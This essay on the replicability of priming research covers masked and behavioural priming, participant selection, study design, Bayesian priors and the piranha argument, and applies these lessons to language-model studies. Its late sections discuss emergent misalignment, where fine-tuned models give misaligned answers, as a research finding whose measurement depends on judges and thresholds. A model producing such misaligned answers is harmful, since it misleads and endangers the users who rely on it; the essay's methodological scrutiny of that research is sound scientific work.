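Few studies meet all four conditions. The conditions also conflict in practice, since asking about the prime on every trial encourages people to look for it. Social psychologists often relied on much weaker evidence. In a 2010 study, fast-food logos shown for 12 milliseconds supposedly made people impatient. The only evidence that nobody recognised the logos was that participants, when asked afterwards, said they had seen blocks of colour. Doyen and colleagues point out that a weaker test is enough if the finding would be just as interesting when people had seen the prime. A claim about subliminal influence needs the stricter test because it depends on people not having recognised the prime.

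Even a good forced-choice test can miss awareness if it collects too little data. In 1998, Dehaene's team tested awareness of the primes in two groups of six and seven people, who were right 56% and 54% of the time. Neither result differed significantly from chance. In their replication, Meyen and colleagues had 24 people complete 256 trials each and found nearly the same accuracy, 54.9%, but it was now clearly above chance. When they kept only seven participants and 112 trials from each, to match one of the original tests, the result was no longer significant. The original participants could probably tell a little about the primes, but the tests were too small to show it.

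The problem also affects research on priming by sentence structure. *The Conscious Side of 'Subliminal' Linguistic Priming* (2025), a meta-analysis of this research, found that visibility tests had low statistical power and that participants were aware of the supposedly subliminal words at above-chance levels.

### Why choosing people who scored at chance misleads

The psychologist David Shanks explained in 2017 that removing participants who seem to have seen the primes, then analysing the rest, can create an unconscious effect where there is none. This happens because of regression to the mean. People selected for an extreme score will on average score closer to the group's mean when tested again, because luck contributed to the first score.

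Suppose 100 people can each identify a prime 55% of the time, and each takes a test of 100 trials. By luck, about 18 of them will get 50 or fewer right. A researcher who keeps only those 18 will have a group that averages about 48% and appears to have seen nothing. If they took the test again, they would average 55%. During the priming task, they could see the primes as well as the people the researcher removed, so any priming they show is no more unconscious.

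Meyen and colleagues examined 15 influential studies. Five had excluded participants in this way, and these produced some of the largest apparent advantages for unconscious processing. *How (not) to demonstrate unconscious priming*, which reports new data on semantic priming, also warns against selecting data afterwards and shows how much the conclusion depends on the method of analysis.

Instead of selecting participants in this way, Greenwald and colleagues plotted each person's priming against their score on the visibility test. They then fitted a line to estimate how much priming someone with a *d′* of zero would show. The estimate was significantly above zero for all three prime durations. Chance errors in the visibility scores can inflate such an estimate too. The team replied that this would require a rising line and average visibility well above zero. Their lines were roughly flat,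 and average visibility was noticeably above zero only for the 50-millisecond primes.

This is a good answer, but commentators still questioned whether a later study using the same method had really found priming in people who could not detect the primes at all. Greenwald and Draine (1998) replied to them in *Distinguishing Unconscious From Conscious Cognition*.

### When has anyone shown a hidden effect?

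Meyen and colleagues raise a more basic objection to the usual argument that people must have processed more of the prime than they could report. The argument combines two results that come from different calculations. The first is that people are poor at identifying the prime, which is measured by how well someone can classify a single prime. The second is that the prime has a clear effect on their reaction times, which is measured as a difference between averages over thousands of trials.

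The team illustrates the mistake with birth weights. Newborn boys weigh about 100 grams more than girls on average, but the weights overlap so much that someone who guesses a baby's sex from its weight will be right only about 55% of the time. If the same person writes down the weights of 3,000 boys and 3,000 girls, the difference between the averages will be unmistakable, at nearly ten times its standard error. It would be silly to conclude that the person unconsciously knows each baby's sex, because the guesses and the averages contain the same information.

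A fair comparison needs both tasks on the same scale, so the team classified each participant's trials as congruent if they were faster than that participant's median reaction time and incongruent if they were slower. In their replication of the number experiment, this classification was right 54.9% of the time, as were participants' own guesses about the primes. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in *d′* ran from −0.15 to 0.12, so any advantage of reaction times over guesses would have to be small.

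They then estimated the same comparison for the 15 published studies, using methods chosen to favour finding a hidden effect. The original researchers had claimed a hidden effect in 44 conditions. The reanalysis confirmed it in eight of these, found no significant difference in 35, and found a significant difference in the opposite direction in one.

Zerweck and colleagues checked whether the original timing had missed the right conditions. They gave separate groups primes lasting from 10 to 80 milliseconds. At 40 milliseconds, priming was significant but identification was not significantly better than chance, which many researchers would have taken as proof of unconscious processing. Yet participants identified the primes with about 53% accuracy, and inferring the primes from their reaction times was about as accurate. With longer primes, identification improved much faster than priming.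 At 80 milliseconds, participants identified about 75% of the primes, while inferences from their reaction times were correct only 55% of the time.

This doesn't prove that participants consciously saw the 43-millisecond primes, because guesses that are right 55% of the time may themselves draw on information the person isn't aware of. But the number experiments don't show that primes influence people beyond what their guesses reveal.

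The evidence is better for simpler stimuli. Meyen and colleagues accept a 2002 experiment by Thomas Schmidt, in which people saw colour primes for 10 milliseconds and then moved a finger towards a target of a given colour. Their movements revealed more about the primes than they could report. Dehaene describes 2003 experiments by Vorberg and colleagues in which priming grew steadily as the interval between prime and target increased, while participants' ability to identify the prime's direction stayed at chance. With other timings, identification could get worse as the interval increased, without a matching fall in priming. These results are hard to explain by weak conscious perception, which should strengthen or weaken priming and identification together. In *Better evidence for unconscious priming*, Meyen and Franz recommend combining evidence of this kind with a direct comparison of the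 two tasks.

### Subliminal claims that failed or shrank

The most famous subliminal effect never had usable evidence. In 1957 the market researcher James Vicary announced that he had flashed "Drink Coca-Cola" and "Eat popcorn" on a cinema screen in New Jersey for 1/3000 of a second at a time, and that Coca-Cola sales had risen by about 18% and popcorn sales by about 58%. He did not publish the data, and in 1962 he admitted he had collected too little for it to be meaningful.

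Self-help tapes with spoken messages too faint to hear became a large business. Greenwald, who later helped to establish masked priming, tested them with colleagues in 1991. Volunteers who wanted a better memory or more self-esteem took home commercial tapes for one or the other, but the team had swapped half of the labels. Neither the volunteers nor the people testing them knew who had which tape. The tapes did not produce the effects their makers claimed. Scores for both memory and self-esteem rose somewhat whichever tape people had used. More than a third of the volunteers believed they had improved in whatever the label promised, which would have looked like evidence that the tapes worked if all the labels had been correct.

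Academic claims of subliminal effects have usually shrunk rather than vanished. In 2014 ten Brinke and colleagues reported that people detect liars better unconsciously than consciously. Participants watched videos of suspects and correctly judged whether they were lying 49.6% of the time. But when a masked picture of a suspect appeared before a word such as "deceitful" or "honest", participants classified the word faster if it fitted what the suspect had done. Franz and von Luxburg used the reaction times from the team's shared data to classify the suspects and got 50.6% right, which was not significantly better than the participants' deliberate judgements.

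In 2012 Sklar and colleagues made a still more surprising claim, that people can do arithmetic unconsciously. They showed problems such as "9 − 3 − 4" to one eye while rapidly changing patterns in the other eye kept participants from noticing the problems. This method can hide an image for much longer than a mask can. Participants then read a visible number aloud, and were faster when it was the answer to a hidden subtraction, but not a hidden addition.

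Shanks criticised the study for analysing only people who had seemed unaware of the sums, which exposes it to regression to the mean. Pieter Moors and Guido Hesselmann reanalysed the data in 2018 and still found some evidence of priming, but it was generally weak once they allowed for differences between the target numbers. The supposed difference between subtraction and addition also disappeared when they tested it directly. They judged the evidence for unconscious arithmetic inconclusive.

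## What separated the sound effects from the spurious ones

Whether people notice a cue tells us little about whether its effect is real. Masked priming held up, and its hidden primes kept people from guessing what the experimenter wanted. But semantic priming is at least as reliable, even though people can usually read every prime. Among the effects that failed, some used visible cues, such as the old-age words, and others used hidden ones, such as the faint messages on self-help tapes.

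The reliable experiments also usually tested each person many times, measured the response almost immediately and asked for a simple choice between two keys. Because these features tend to occur together, it is hard to tell which of them made the experiments reliable.

### Many trials per person

Sherman and Rivers (2021) argue in *There's Nothing Social about Social Priming* that experimental design distinguishes the controversial studies better than their subject matter does. Social psychologists study prejudice with priming tasks that work reliably. In the Weapons Identification Task, for example, people briefly see a Black or white face and then classify an object as a gun or a tool. The task is plainly social, yet critics rarely count it as social priming. Tasks like this almost always use within-subjects designs, whereas all 29 priming effects in the relevant chapter of Kahneman's *Thinking,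 Fast and Slow* came from between-subjects designs.

To show how much design matters, Sherman and Rivers analysed data from four reliable tasks in two ways. They first used all of each person's trials, as usual, and found clear priming in every task. They then kept only each person's first trial, as if the experiment had been a between-subjects study. All four effects were still in the expected direction, but only the weapons task's effect remained significant, and barely (*p* = 0.048). The average width of the confidence intervals grew from 0.22 to 0.75 in standardised units.

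They also estimated how many people each design would need for 80% power:

| Task | What people do | Within-subjects | Between-subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical decision | Decide whether letters form a word | 17 | 602 |
| Stroop | Name the ink colour of a colour word | 21 | 404 |
| Weapons identification | Classify an object as a gun or a tool | 67 | 102 |
| Stereotype misperception | Judge how threatening a blurred face looks | 74 | 792 |

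(These numbers match a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in only one direction. With the more usual two-sided test, the 602 would be about 760.)

Simple algebra shows where the advantage comes from. Suppose a reaction time is the sum of a person's usual speed, the priming effect if there is one, and random noise. Let *P* be the standard deviation of usual speed between people, *T* that of the noise between trials, and *E* that of the priming effect between people. If there are *n* people in each of two groups and each completes one trial, the squared standard error of the difference between the groups is about

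2(*P*² + *T*²) / *n*

The standard error measures how far the estimate typically falls from the true value. If instead *n* people each complete *k* trials in both conditions, subtracting one average from the other cancels each person's usual speed, and the squared standard error is

(*E*² + 2*T*²/*k*) / *n*

Suppose *P* is 100 milliseconds, *T* is 150, *E* is 30 and the true priming effect is 30. With 20 people per group and one trial each, the standard error is 57 milliseconds, nearly twice the effect. With 20 people in total, each completing 50 trials per condition, it is 9.5 milliseconds, less than a third of the effect. Repeating trials accounts for only part of this improvement. If each person in the two separate groups completed 50 trials, the standard error would still be 32 milliseconds, because more trials don't reduce *P*. They don't reduce *E*²/*n* either, which shrinks only when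 more people take part.

Sherman and Rivers calculate that the 1996 walking experiment, with 15 people per group and one walk each, had 80% power to detect an effect only if its *d* was about 1.06 or more.

### Can better design rescue behavioural priming?

The reanalysis shows that a weak design can hide a real effect, but not that every failure hides one. To find out which do, researchers have to test the doubtful effects with enough people or a better design.

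*Replicable effects of primes on human behavior* (Payne, Brown-Iannuzzi and Loersch, 2016) used a better design. Participants saw two playing cards and decided whether to bet or pass, as in blackjack. Just after the cards appeared, a word such as *gamble* or *fold* flashed up for 300 milliseconds, long enough to read. Each participant made this decision many times, with both kinds of words. Across six experiments with 988 people, the words consistently affected the bets, but only when the cards didn't make the choice obvious.

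So primes can affect decisions as well as the speed of recognising words. Payne and colleagues suggested that the earlier failures might largely reflect weak designs. Shanks replied in *Misunderstanding the Behavior Priming Controversy* (2017) that design "sheds minimal light" on the dispute. He accepted that the words had affected the bets, but pointed out that Payne's team had not shown that priming was more consistent in within-subjects designs. Other researchers had already primed decisions in this way. In one 2015 experiment, an image that participants associated with past winnings increased risky choices by about 15%. Shanks also cited a 2007 within-subjects study of romantic priming, a line of research that later did badly in replications, so a within-subjects design evidently does not guarantee a reliable effect.

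The doubtful effects haven't appeared in larger samples either. Gomes and McCullough (2015) tested whether religious words make people more generous in an economic game, and found no effect with 455 people in the two main conditions. *Romance, risk, and replication* (Shanks, Vadillo and colleagues, 2015) examined claims that romantic or sexual primes, such as photographs of attractive women, make men take more risks and spend more conspicuously. Its eight studies, with more than 1,600 participants in total, all failed to replicate the effect. Sherman and Rivers, who count nine experiments and 1,325 people, say this work had at least 80% power to detect an effect as small as *d* = 0.14. They agree that the original finding was most likely a false positive.

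In the 70 close replications that Mac Giolla's team collected, sample size explained at most about 2.5% of the variation in effects. Larger replications succeeded less often, the opposite of what we would expect if low power had been the main reason for the failures. However, the team had to exclude within-subjects studies because most don't report the figures needed to calculate a comparable effect size. Their collection therefore can't show what would happen if the classic experiments were repeated with a better design.

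Sherman and Rivers say explicitly that design is not the sole explanation for the failures, and that many of the effects might not replicate even in well-powered studies. In their reply to critics, *A Final Word on Train Wrecks* (2021), they add that in most cases nobody knows the cause. They estimate that a fair test of the walking effect would need at least 388 people, even on the very optimistic assumption that the effect is as large as the average in their four tasks. Five published and unpublished reports together had 447 people, and Sherman and Rivers conclude that any effect must be much smaller than Bargh reported, though they consider its exact status unsettled.

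Study design explains why researchers could measure some small effects precisely but could not trust small studies of others, though it doesn't explain why well-powered studies found no effect.

### The delay before the response

Another possible explanation is that priming is real but brief, so studies with a long delay test for it after it has gone. Greenwald's team varied the delay in masked priming and showed that it matters. In the betting experiments, the options appeared 100 milliseconds after the word disappeared. But Shanks notes that in one large collection of studies on primed goals, the delay was typically between three and eight minutes.

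Delay alone can't separate the sound effects from the spurious ones, because Sherman and Rivers list several studies that found reliable priming over longer intervals. They say that every theory predicts weaker effects as the delay grows, but that few researchers have measured how quickly this happens. Some claims about behavioural priming contradicted this prediction. Bargh and colleagues reported in 2001 that words about achievement improved performance more after a five-minute delay, supposedly because an unfulfilled goal grows stronger. Harris and colleagues included the delay in their second replication, with 66 people, and still found no effect.

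Evidence from very short delays may also be a poor guide to longer ones. In the stereotype misperception task, people see a Black or white face before they judge how threatening a blurred face looks. Sherman and Rivers left a gap of 0, 50 or 175 milliseconds between the two faces, and priming occurred each time. With no gap, their data fitted two explanations equally well. People might mistake their reaction to the first face for a reaction to the second, or the first face might activate a stereotype that conflicts with the right answer. With the longer gaps, the conflict explanation fitted better. If the process can change within a fifth of a second, we can't assume it's the same minutes later.

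No one has run a behavioural priming experiment that varies only the delay. Until such an experiment finds an effect at short delays that disappears at long ones, the long delays remain only a plausible reason for the failures.

### From the prime to the outcome

In the betting experiments, the prime named one of the two possible responses. Thinking about professors is much less directly connected to knowing more trivia. One of the original quiz questions was how many spots a die has in total. Shanks argues that a stereotype could help with this only through a rich chain of connected concepts, whereas conventional priming usually transfers very narrowly between tasks.

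Priming may also work better when people have only two options. The pseudonymous blogger Neuroskeptic, in *Social Priming*, suggests that when two choices are about equally good, even an irrelevant prompt can determine which one a person picks. It is much less obvious why thinking about a group should make anyone behave like its members. Sherman and Rivers consider a similar idea but point out that the opposite prediction is just as sensible, because people rarely make mistakes when deciding whether letters form a word, which leaves little for a prime to change, while walking speed can vary freely.

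Behaviour is also hard to define. Critics often distinguish real behaviour from pressing a button, but the professor experiment measured answers to multiple-choice questions, and some reliable tasks have people press a button to "shoot" an armed man. A short path from prime to outcome may make priming more likely, but it is not enough. In the hostility replications the two were very close, yet the effect was near zero.

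### Knowing when an effect should disappear

A good explanation of an effect also predicts when there should be none. Shanks wrote a simple model of the betting task that does this. It adds up the evidence for betting:

*E* = *H* + *W* × *V* − 12.5

Here *E* is the total evidence (not the *E* of the earlier formula), and *H* is the value of the two cards. *V* is +1 after a word such as *gamble* and −1 after a word such as *fold*, and *W* is the weight that the participant gives to the word. The model then turns the evidence into a probability:

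probability of betting = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−0.7*E*))

This curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Shanks set *W* at 0.3 for people who had been told to ignore the words. With cards worth 13, the model gives a 64% chance of betting after *gamble* and 53% after *fold*. With cards worth 17, the chances are 97% and 95%. The word's small influence matters when the decision is close but hardly matters when the cards make the choice obvious. Payne's team found this pattern repeatedly.

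The model has no unconscious process in it, and Shanks used it to question whether the influence was hidden at all. On the critical hands, winning was completely random, so participants lost nothing by following the word and saved themselves some effort. Payne's team had tried to separate deliberate from automatic influence by telling participants in one condition to ignore the words and in another that the words were useful hints. They calculated

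*C* = (share matching the word when it was a hint) − (share matching when told to ignore it)

*A* = (share matching when told to ignore it) / (1 − *C*)

and took a value of *A* above 0.5 as evidence of automatic influence. Shanks asks us to imagine people with complete control. They sometimes follow the hints on purpose, so that 62% of their choices match, and when told to ignore the words they close their eyes, so that 50% match by chance. *C* is then 0.12 and *A* is 0.57, although there was no automatic influence at all.

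One of the six experiments masked the words and showed them for only 12 milliseconds, and its result was much weaker. The words affected bets differently depending on the cards but had no significant effect overall. On the critical hands, 53 people leaned towards the word, 46 leaned away from it and 16 did neither. The betting experiments are therefore good evidence that a visible cue can tip a close decision, but only weak evidence for a subliminal effect.

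Behavioural priming researchers also named conditions that affected their results, but often only after seeing the data. Replication Index describes two studies from 2002 in which old-age words slowed only highly self-conscious people. The overall effects were moderate but not significant. Such a condition could be real, but researchers need to predict it and then test it in a new experiment. Sherman and Rivers likewise see little value in conditions proposed after the fact. They accept that weak theory made the controversial findings hard to explain, although they say critics have paid little attention to theories developed since.

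A proposed mechanism gives researchers a prediction that could fail, which makes a success harder to attribute to luck. It doesn't make the effect real, though, and researchers can have the wrong theory about a real effect.

### Independent teams and missing failures

Replication by independent teams is the best sign that an effect is sound, though again it isn't what makes the effect sound. Relying on it can also lead to a circular argument. Sherman and Rivers complain that whenever they offered critics a reliable example of social priming, the critics said it didn't count. If "social priming" means only the studies that failed, then it fails to replicate by definition.

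The complaint is fair against some critics, but less so against Mac Giolla's team. The team preregistered its search and criteria, looked for studies in which a prime affected thoughts, attitudes or behaviour, and included replications whatever the result. Christine Harris and other critics asked why Sherman and Rivers had supported their own examples of reliable tasks with the original articles rather than large preregistered replications. Sherman and Rivers answered that researchers had repeated the best-known tasks thousands of times, in some cases with preregistered analyses, and that nobody makes the same demand of the Stroop effect.

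Selective publication can explain how so many findings appeared without real effects behind them. In the published results on romantic primes, Shanks and colleagues found strong signs of publication bias, *p*-hacking (trying different analyses or outcomes until one is significant), or both. Sundie and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the original studies, objected that Shanks's team had chosen results arbitrarily and included too few. In *Still No Evidence that Risk-Taking and Consumer Choices can be Primed*, Shanks and Vadillo (2019) replied that they had counted the effects the original authors predicted, significant or not, because publication depends mainly on those. For example, in one study the prediction was that men would take more risks but women would not, so they included only the result for men. This rule is sensible because including results that weren't needed for publication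 would dilute the signs of bias.

The replications don't depend on that choice. The largest was preregistered and had 650 participants. It compared loss aversion in 222 people who received a romantic prime and 222 who did not, and found no difference at any age.

Selection distorts results most when the design is weak. In the reaction-time example above, the true effect was 30 milliseconds. With one trial from each of 20 people per group, a result has to reach about 115 milliseconds to be significant, so every significant result in the right direction overstates the true effect by a factor of nearly four or more. With 50 trials per condition from each of 20 people, the threshold is about 20 milliseconds, so a typical result is significant without selection. Harris and colleagues were puzzled that well-known studies of primed goals reported effects of 0.5 to 1, much larger than the effect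 they cite for semantic priming, even though the supposed path from the prime to the response was much longer. Selection combined with weak designs may explain this.

Masked priming had unpublished failures too, but Greenwald's team then found a procedure strong enough for doubters to test. Researchers on behavioural priming never found one.

Nobody has varied all these features separately, so the evidence supports only some of them as causes of success. The last column of the table shows which features those are and which merely accompany success.

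| Feature | Masked priming | Semantic priming | Behavioural priming | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime hard to see | Yes | Usually not | Usually not | Does not separate sound from failed effects |
| Many trials, with each person in every condition | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Established cause of precise estimates, but not a full explanation of the failures |
| Delay before the response | About a tenth of a second | Usually short, sometimes much longer | Often minutes | Established cause of weaker masked priming; elsewhere only goes with success |
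| Outcome | Usually a choice of two keys | Usually a choice of two keys | Often free or with many options | Only goes with success |
| Limits that a new study can predict | Yes, especially timing | Yes, from how related the words are | Often proposed afterwards | Only goes with success, but makes a claim easier to test |
| Success by independent teams | Yes | Yes | None in 52 close replications | Sign of a real effect, not a cause |
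| Selective publication | Yes, in early work | Many replications make it less important | Strong evidence | Established cause of exaggerated and false findings |

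## How much evidence a surprising claim needs

Most readers meet a striking finding before anyone has tried to repeat it. How far they should believe it depends partly on the study's design and partly on how plausible the claim was to begin with. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, combines the two. In its odds form, it is

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

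The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting the result if the claim is true divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. For a statistically significant result, this ratio is the study's power divided by its false-positive rate, which is 5% if the researchers keep to the usual convention.

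### A worked example

Suppose psychologists test 1,000 claims, of which 100 are true. Their studies have 20% power, about as much as a walking experiment with 30 people has if the true *d* is 0.42. They will detect 20 of the true claims. They will also get significant results for 5% of the 900 false ones, which makes 45. Only 20 of the 65 positive findings, or 31%, are true. In general,

share of positive findings that are true = (prior × power) / (prior × power + (1 − prior) × false-positive rate)

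where the prior is the probability of the claim before the study. The odds form gives the same answer more quickly: 1/9 × 0.20/0.05 = 4/9, which is a probability of 31%.

If an independent team repeats one of these 65 studies with 90% power, a success multiplies the odds that the effect is real by 0.90/0.05, or 18. This raises the odds from 4/9 to 8, a probability of 89%. A failure instead multiplies the odds of 4/9 by 0.10/0.95, which lowers the probability to about 4%. In this example, the replication is stronger evidence than the original only because it has more power.

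### Flexible analysis

The false-positive rate is 5% only if the researchers' choice of analysis doesn't depend on the data. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) simulated what happens when it does. The simulations generated random data with no effect, starting with 20 observations per group, and counted how often at least one of several ordinary analyses came out significant.

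| What the researcher is free to do | False positives |
|---|---|
| Measure two related outcomes and use either one or their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 people per group if the first 20 give no significant result | 7.7% |
| Control for gender, or test whether the effect differs by gender | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and report any two of them, or all three | 12.6% |
| Choose outcomes, add people and use gender | 30.9% |
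| All of the above | 60.7% |

Any of these choices can be defensible. In some 30 articles on reaction times, the team found that researchers had discarded responses as too slow at cut-offs ranging from one to five seconds.

They also ran a real experiment. According to their dates of birth, students who listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger than students who heard an instrumental piece (*p* = 0.040). A song can't change anyone's date of birth. The team's first, brief report left out a third group that heard another song, ten other questions the students answered, and the team's checks of the results after about every ten participants. The difference was significant only after they adjusted for the age of the students' fathers.

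If flexible analysis raises the false-positive rate in the worked example to 30%, the 900 false claims produce 270 positive findings, and the share of positive findings that are true falls to 20 in 290, or about 7%. That is below the prior of 10%, which would make a significant result evidence against the claim. This happens because the calculation keeps power at 20%, although the same flexibility also helps true effects reach significance. If flexible analysis turns the same fraction of non-significant results into significant ones for true and false claims, power rises to 41% and the share is 13%. Both shares are close to the prior, so the finding should change readers' confidence in the claim only slightly.

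Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) later pointed out that small studies can miss even obvious effects. People who like eggs say they eat egg salad more often than people who dislike eggs, but a study with fewer than 50 people per group won't detect this consistently. So when small studies of a subtle effect keep succeeding, flexible analysis is a more likely explanation than luck. Simmons and his colleagues now recommend preregistering every study that collects new data.

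Researchers studying language models have similar choices to make. *Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge* reports that three LLM judges scoring the same 400 answers gave misalignment rates of 9.85%, 5.75% and 0.50%. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the rate also depends on the threshold and the questions.

### Where a prior can come from

The prior of 10% was an assumption, and past replications are one way to check it. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers, published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. By the usual criterion, a significant effect in the original direction, 49% of the papers replicated, and the rate was the same for psychology alone. Twelve other criteria gave rates from 29% to 75%.

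This 49% describes findings that had already reached significance and been published, so it corresponds to the 31% in the example, not to the prior in the formula. Using it as the prior and then applying the original study's likelihood ratio would count that study twice. To get the prior, we have to work backwards. If half of published findings are true and the original studies had a likelihood ratio of 4, as in the example, then about 20% of all the claims tested were true.

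Studies that journals accept before the results exist give a more direct estimate, because nobody has filtered out the failures. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a comparison in which 44% of such psychology papers reported positive results, against 96% of standard ones. If the studies had 90% power and a 5% false-positive rate, about 46% of the claims they tested were true. This figure is rough, because researchers who choose this format may test different kinds of claims. By either estimate, 10% is low for psychology in general, but it may be reasonable for a claim that most psychologists would find surprising.

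The answer also depends on which findings count as similar. The replication rate is about half for social science as a whole, but none of the 52 independent replications of social priming that Mac Giolla's team collected succeeded. Readers in 1996 could not have known the priming figure. No comparable rate exists yet for findings on language models. In a pilot for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), none of ten papers cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim. The sample is small, and a new paper may not have been replicated yet.

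Forecasts by researchers are another source. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four projects in which researchers traded contracts that paid out if a finding replicated, so the final price served as a probability. Across 103 findings, the markets were right 73% of the time, while a survey of the same people was right 66%. The traders were too optimistic, since the average price implied that 63% of the findings would replicate and only 49% did. Even so, other researchers' doubts help predict which findings are sound.

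It is less clear that this holds for AI research. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), researchers in language processing judged which of two ideas in their own area would work better. The majority vote of five experts was right on 48.9% of 45 pairs, no better than chance. Participants in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) were right on 73% of yes-or-no questions about advances in AI. But many of those advances had already happened, and the study relied on participants to skip the ones they recognised. Neither study tested whether people could predict which findings would replicate.

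### The piranha argument

Theory can also supply a prior. Tosh, Greengard and colleagues (2025), in *The Piranha Problem*, argue that an outcome can't have many large, independent influences, just as a fish tank can't hold many piranhas for long. One of their examples is the 1996 walking experiment, in which the old-age words slowed students by 13%. The argument has four premises:

1. If such words affect walking speed, many other incidental things should too, such as words about sport, a ringing phone or a magazine on a nearby table.
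2. Each of them has a large and consistent effect, say 13%.
3. They occur independently of one another, and their effects add up.
4. Walking speed doesn't vary wildly for no apparent reason.

Suppose there are 100 such influences, each equally likely to speed a person up or slow them down. On a logarithmic scale, each one shifts walking speed by half of log(1.13), or 0.061, in one direction or the other. The standard deviation of the total grows with the square root of their number:

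0.061 × √100 = 0.61, and *e*^0.61 ≈ 1.8

If all four premises were true, unnoticed cues would often make people walk nearly twice as fast as usual, or about half as fast. This doesn't happen, so at least one premise is false. The effects may be closer to 1%, there may be only a few large ones, or several cues may amount to the same influence. The cues might also interfere with each other. In that case, a cue that slows people by 13% in one laboratory might speed them up in another, and the published effect would be of little use for prediction.

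Tosh and colleagues also give a general theorem. If *p* uncorrelated influences each have a correlation of at least *τ* with an outcome, then

*τ* ≤ 1/√*p*

because each accounts for at least a share *τ*² of the outcome's variance, and the shares can't add up to more than 1. When half of the people receive a prime, Bargh's *d* of 1.04 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.46, or 21% of the variance. There is room for at most four such influences on walking speed. If a hundred independent cues seemed equally plausible beforehand, the prior for any one of them having so large an effect would be at most 4%.

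The blog post *The piranha and the polypill* (2025) objects that the limit on the total effect is an assumption of the argument, not a conclusion. In medicine, four treatments could each cut the risk of a heart attack by a fifth, together reducing a risk of 2% to about 0.8%. Their effects don't limit one another in the general population, because people there don't take the combination. The argument is therefore strongest against influences that people supposedly meet every day, such as behavioural primes, and much weaker against new interventions. Tosh and colleagues themselves say that their theorems don't directly call any particular effect into question.

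### Does it carry over to language models?

Language models don't meet the premise that the outcome is stable, because a small change in the prompt can greatly change their answers. Tosh and colleagues imagine 20 influences that each shift the log-odds of a choice by 0.5. Together, 20 shifts in the same direction could raise its probability from 1% to 99%, which Tosh and colleagues consider unrealistic for voters or shoppers. A single instruction in the system prompt can change a language model's choice that much. The bound on correlations still holds, but it limits only each cue's share of the variation, and even a small share can be a large change if the model's answers vary enormously.

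The distinction between a large effect and a predictable one does carry over to language models. *More on the piranha problem, the butterfly effect, unintended consequences*, a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, contrasts small interventions that have large but unpredictable effects with small interventions that supposedly have large, consistent and predictable ones. If a model reacts strongly to many details of its prompt, changing some phrase will quite likely change some answer. One phrase is much less likely to push answers in the same direction whatever else the prompt contains, because all the other details can alter its effect. A claim that a phrase has such a consistent effect needs a lower prior and tests across many prompts.

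The piranha argument is weaker against the findings on fine-tuning. Training a model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favours owls is a deliberate intervention, like the combined heart treatment. The trait passes only between closely matched models, so few teachers could influence a given student this way. Emergent misalignment is a claim that training on one narrow dataset changes many behaviours, whereas the piranha argument is about many causes of a single outcome.

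### When surprise reflects a poor theory

People had some reason to doubt the walking experiment, because everyone has long experience of how people walk. Nobody has comparable experience of what fine-tuning does to a language model. Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment by accident. In a later experiment for *Position* (2026), models fine-tuned on harmless data about aesthetic preferences gave misaligned answers in about 6% of coherent responses, similar to rates reported for some malicious datasets. An obvious explanation of emergent misalignment, that bad examples teach a model to behave badly, would not have predicted this. Researchers' theories have predicted so little about fine-tuning that their surprise at a new result is weak evidence against it.

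A prior can take this doubt into account. Suppose a theory gives a claim a 2% chance of being true. A reader is 60% confident in the theory and would give the claim a 30% chance if the theory were wrong. The prior is then

0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.13

Nearly all of this 13% comes from the possibility that the theory is wrong, so it would barely change if the claim's chance under the theory were 0.1% instead. But ignorance is no reason to favour any particular claim. If almost anything might happen inside a model, researchers can propose many surprising effects, most of which may still be false.

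People will therefore start from different priors. The table shows how their disagreement changes, again assuming 20% power in the original study, 90% power in each replication and a 5% false-positive rate.

| Prior | After the original finding | If one replication fails | If one replication succeeds | If two succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 0.4% | 42% | 93% |
| 10% | 31% | 4% | 89% | 99% |
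| 30% | 63% | 15% | 97% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 80% | 30% | 99% | 99.9% |

Two readers who start out giving a claim a 10% and a 50% chance of being true are 49 percentage points apart after the original finding, but only 10 points apart after one successful replication. Many experiments on language models are easy to repeat, so running a good replication will often resolve more of the disagreement than a long argument about the prior.

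These figures assume that the replication doesn't share the original's flaws. Tyner and colleagues warn that two teams using the same faulty measure can get the same result and both misinterpret it. This is a risk in research on models because teams often reuse each other's tests. The experiment on aesthetic preferences, for example, took its eight questions from Betley's team and followed that team's scoring method. If one false finding in five came from a flaw that the replication repeats, false findings would replicate 24% of the time instead of 5%, and a successful replication would raise the probability that the finding is true from 31% to only about 63%. A team that writes new questions and checks the scoring by hand can provide much stronger evidence than one that reruns the original code.

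## Reading the size of an effect

Readers can judge whether a reported effect is a believable size before anyone has repeated the study. A large effect is sometimes stronger evidence than a small one, but a very large effect from a supposedly slight cause is a reason to check for luck, selective reporting or a mistake.

### Priming beside differences anyone can see

*Priming of Social Distance?* (Pashler, Coburn and Harris, 2012) lists the effect sizes of some well-known priming findings, which the table compares with a few ordinary differences. *MTurk vs. The Lab* (Simmons, 2014) calculates how many people a study needs to detect various obvious differences, and the table's values of *d* for eggs and smoking come from its group sizes.

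| Difference | *d* |
|---|---|
| Young Dutch men are taller than young Dutch women | about 2 |
| Old-age words make people walk more slowly | 1.06 |
| Reminders of money make people work longer before asking for help | 0.86 |
| Reminders of money make people place two chairs further apart | 0.85 |
| Plotting two distant points on graph paper makes people feel less close to their family | 0.76 |
| Reminders of money make people volunteer for less work | 0.66 |
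| Reminders of money make people donate less | 0.64 |
| People who like eggs eat egg salad more often than people who don't | about 0.58 |
| Seeing an American flag makes people rate President Obama lower eight months later | 0.44 |
| Smokers think smoking is less likely to kill someone than non-smokers do | about 0.33 |
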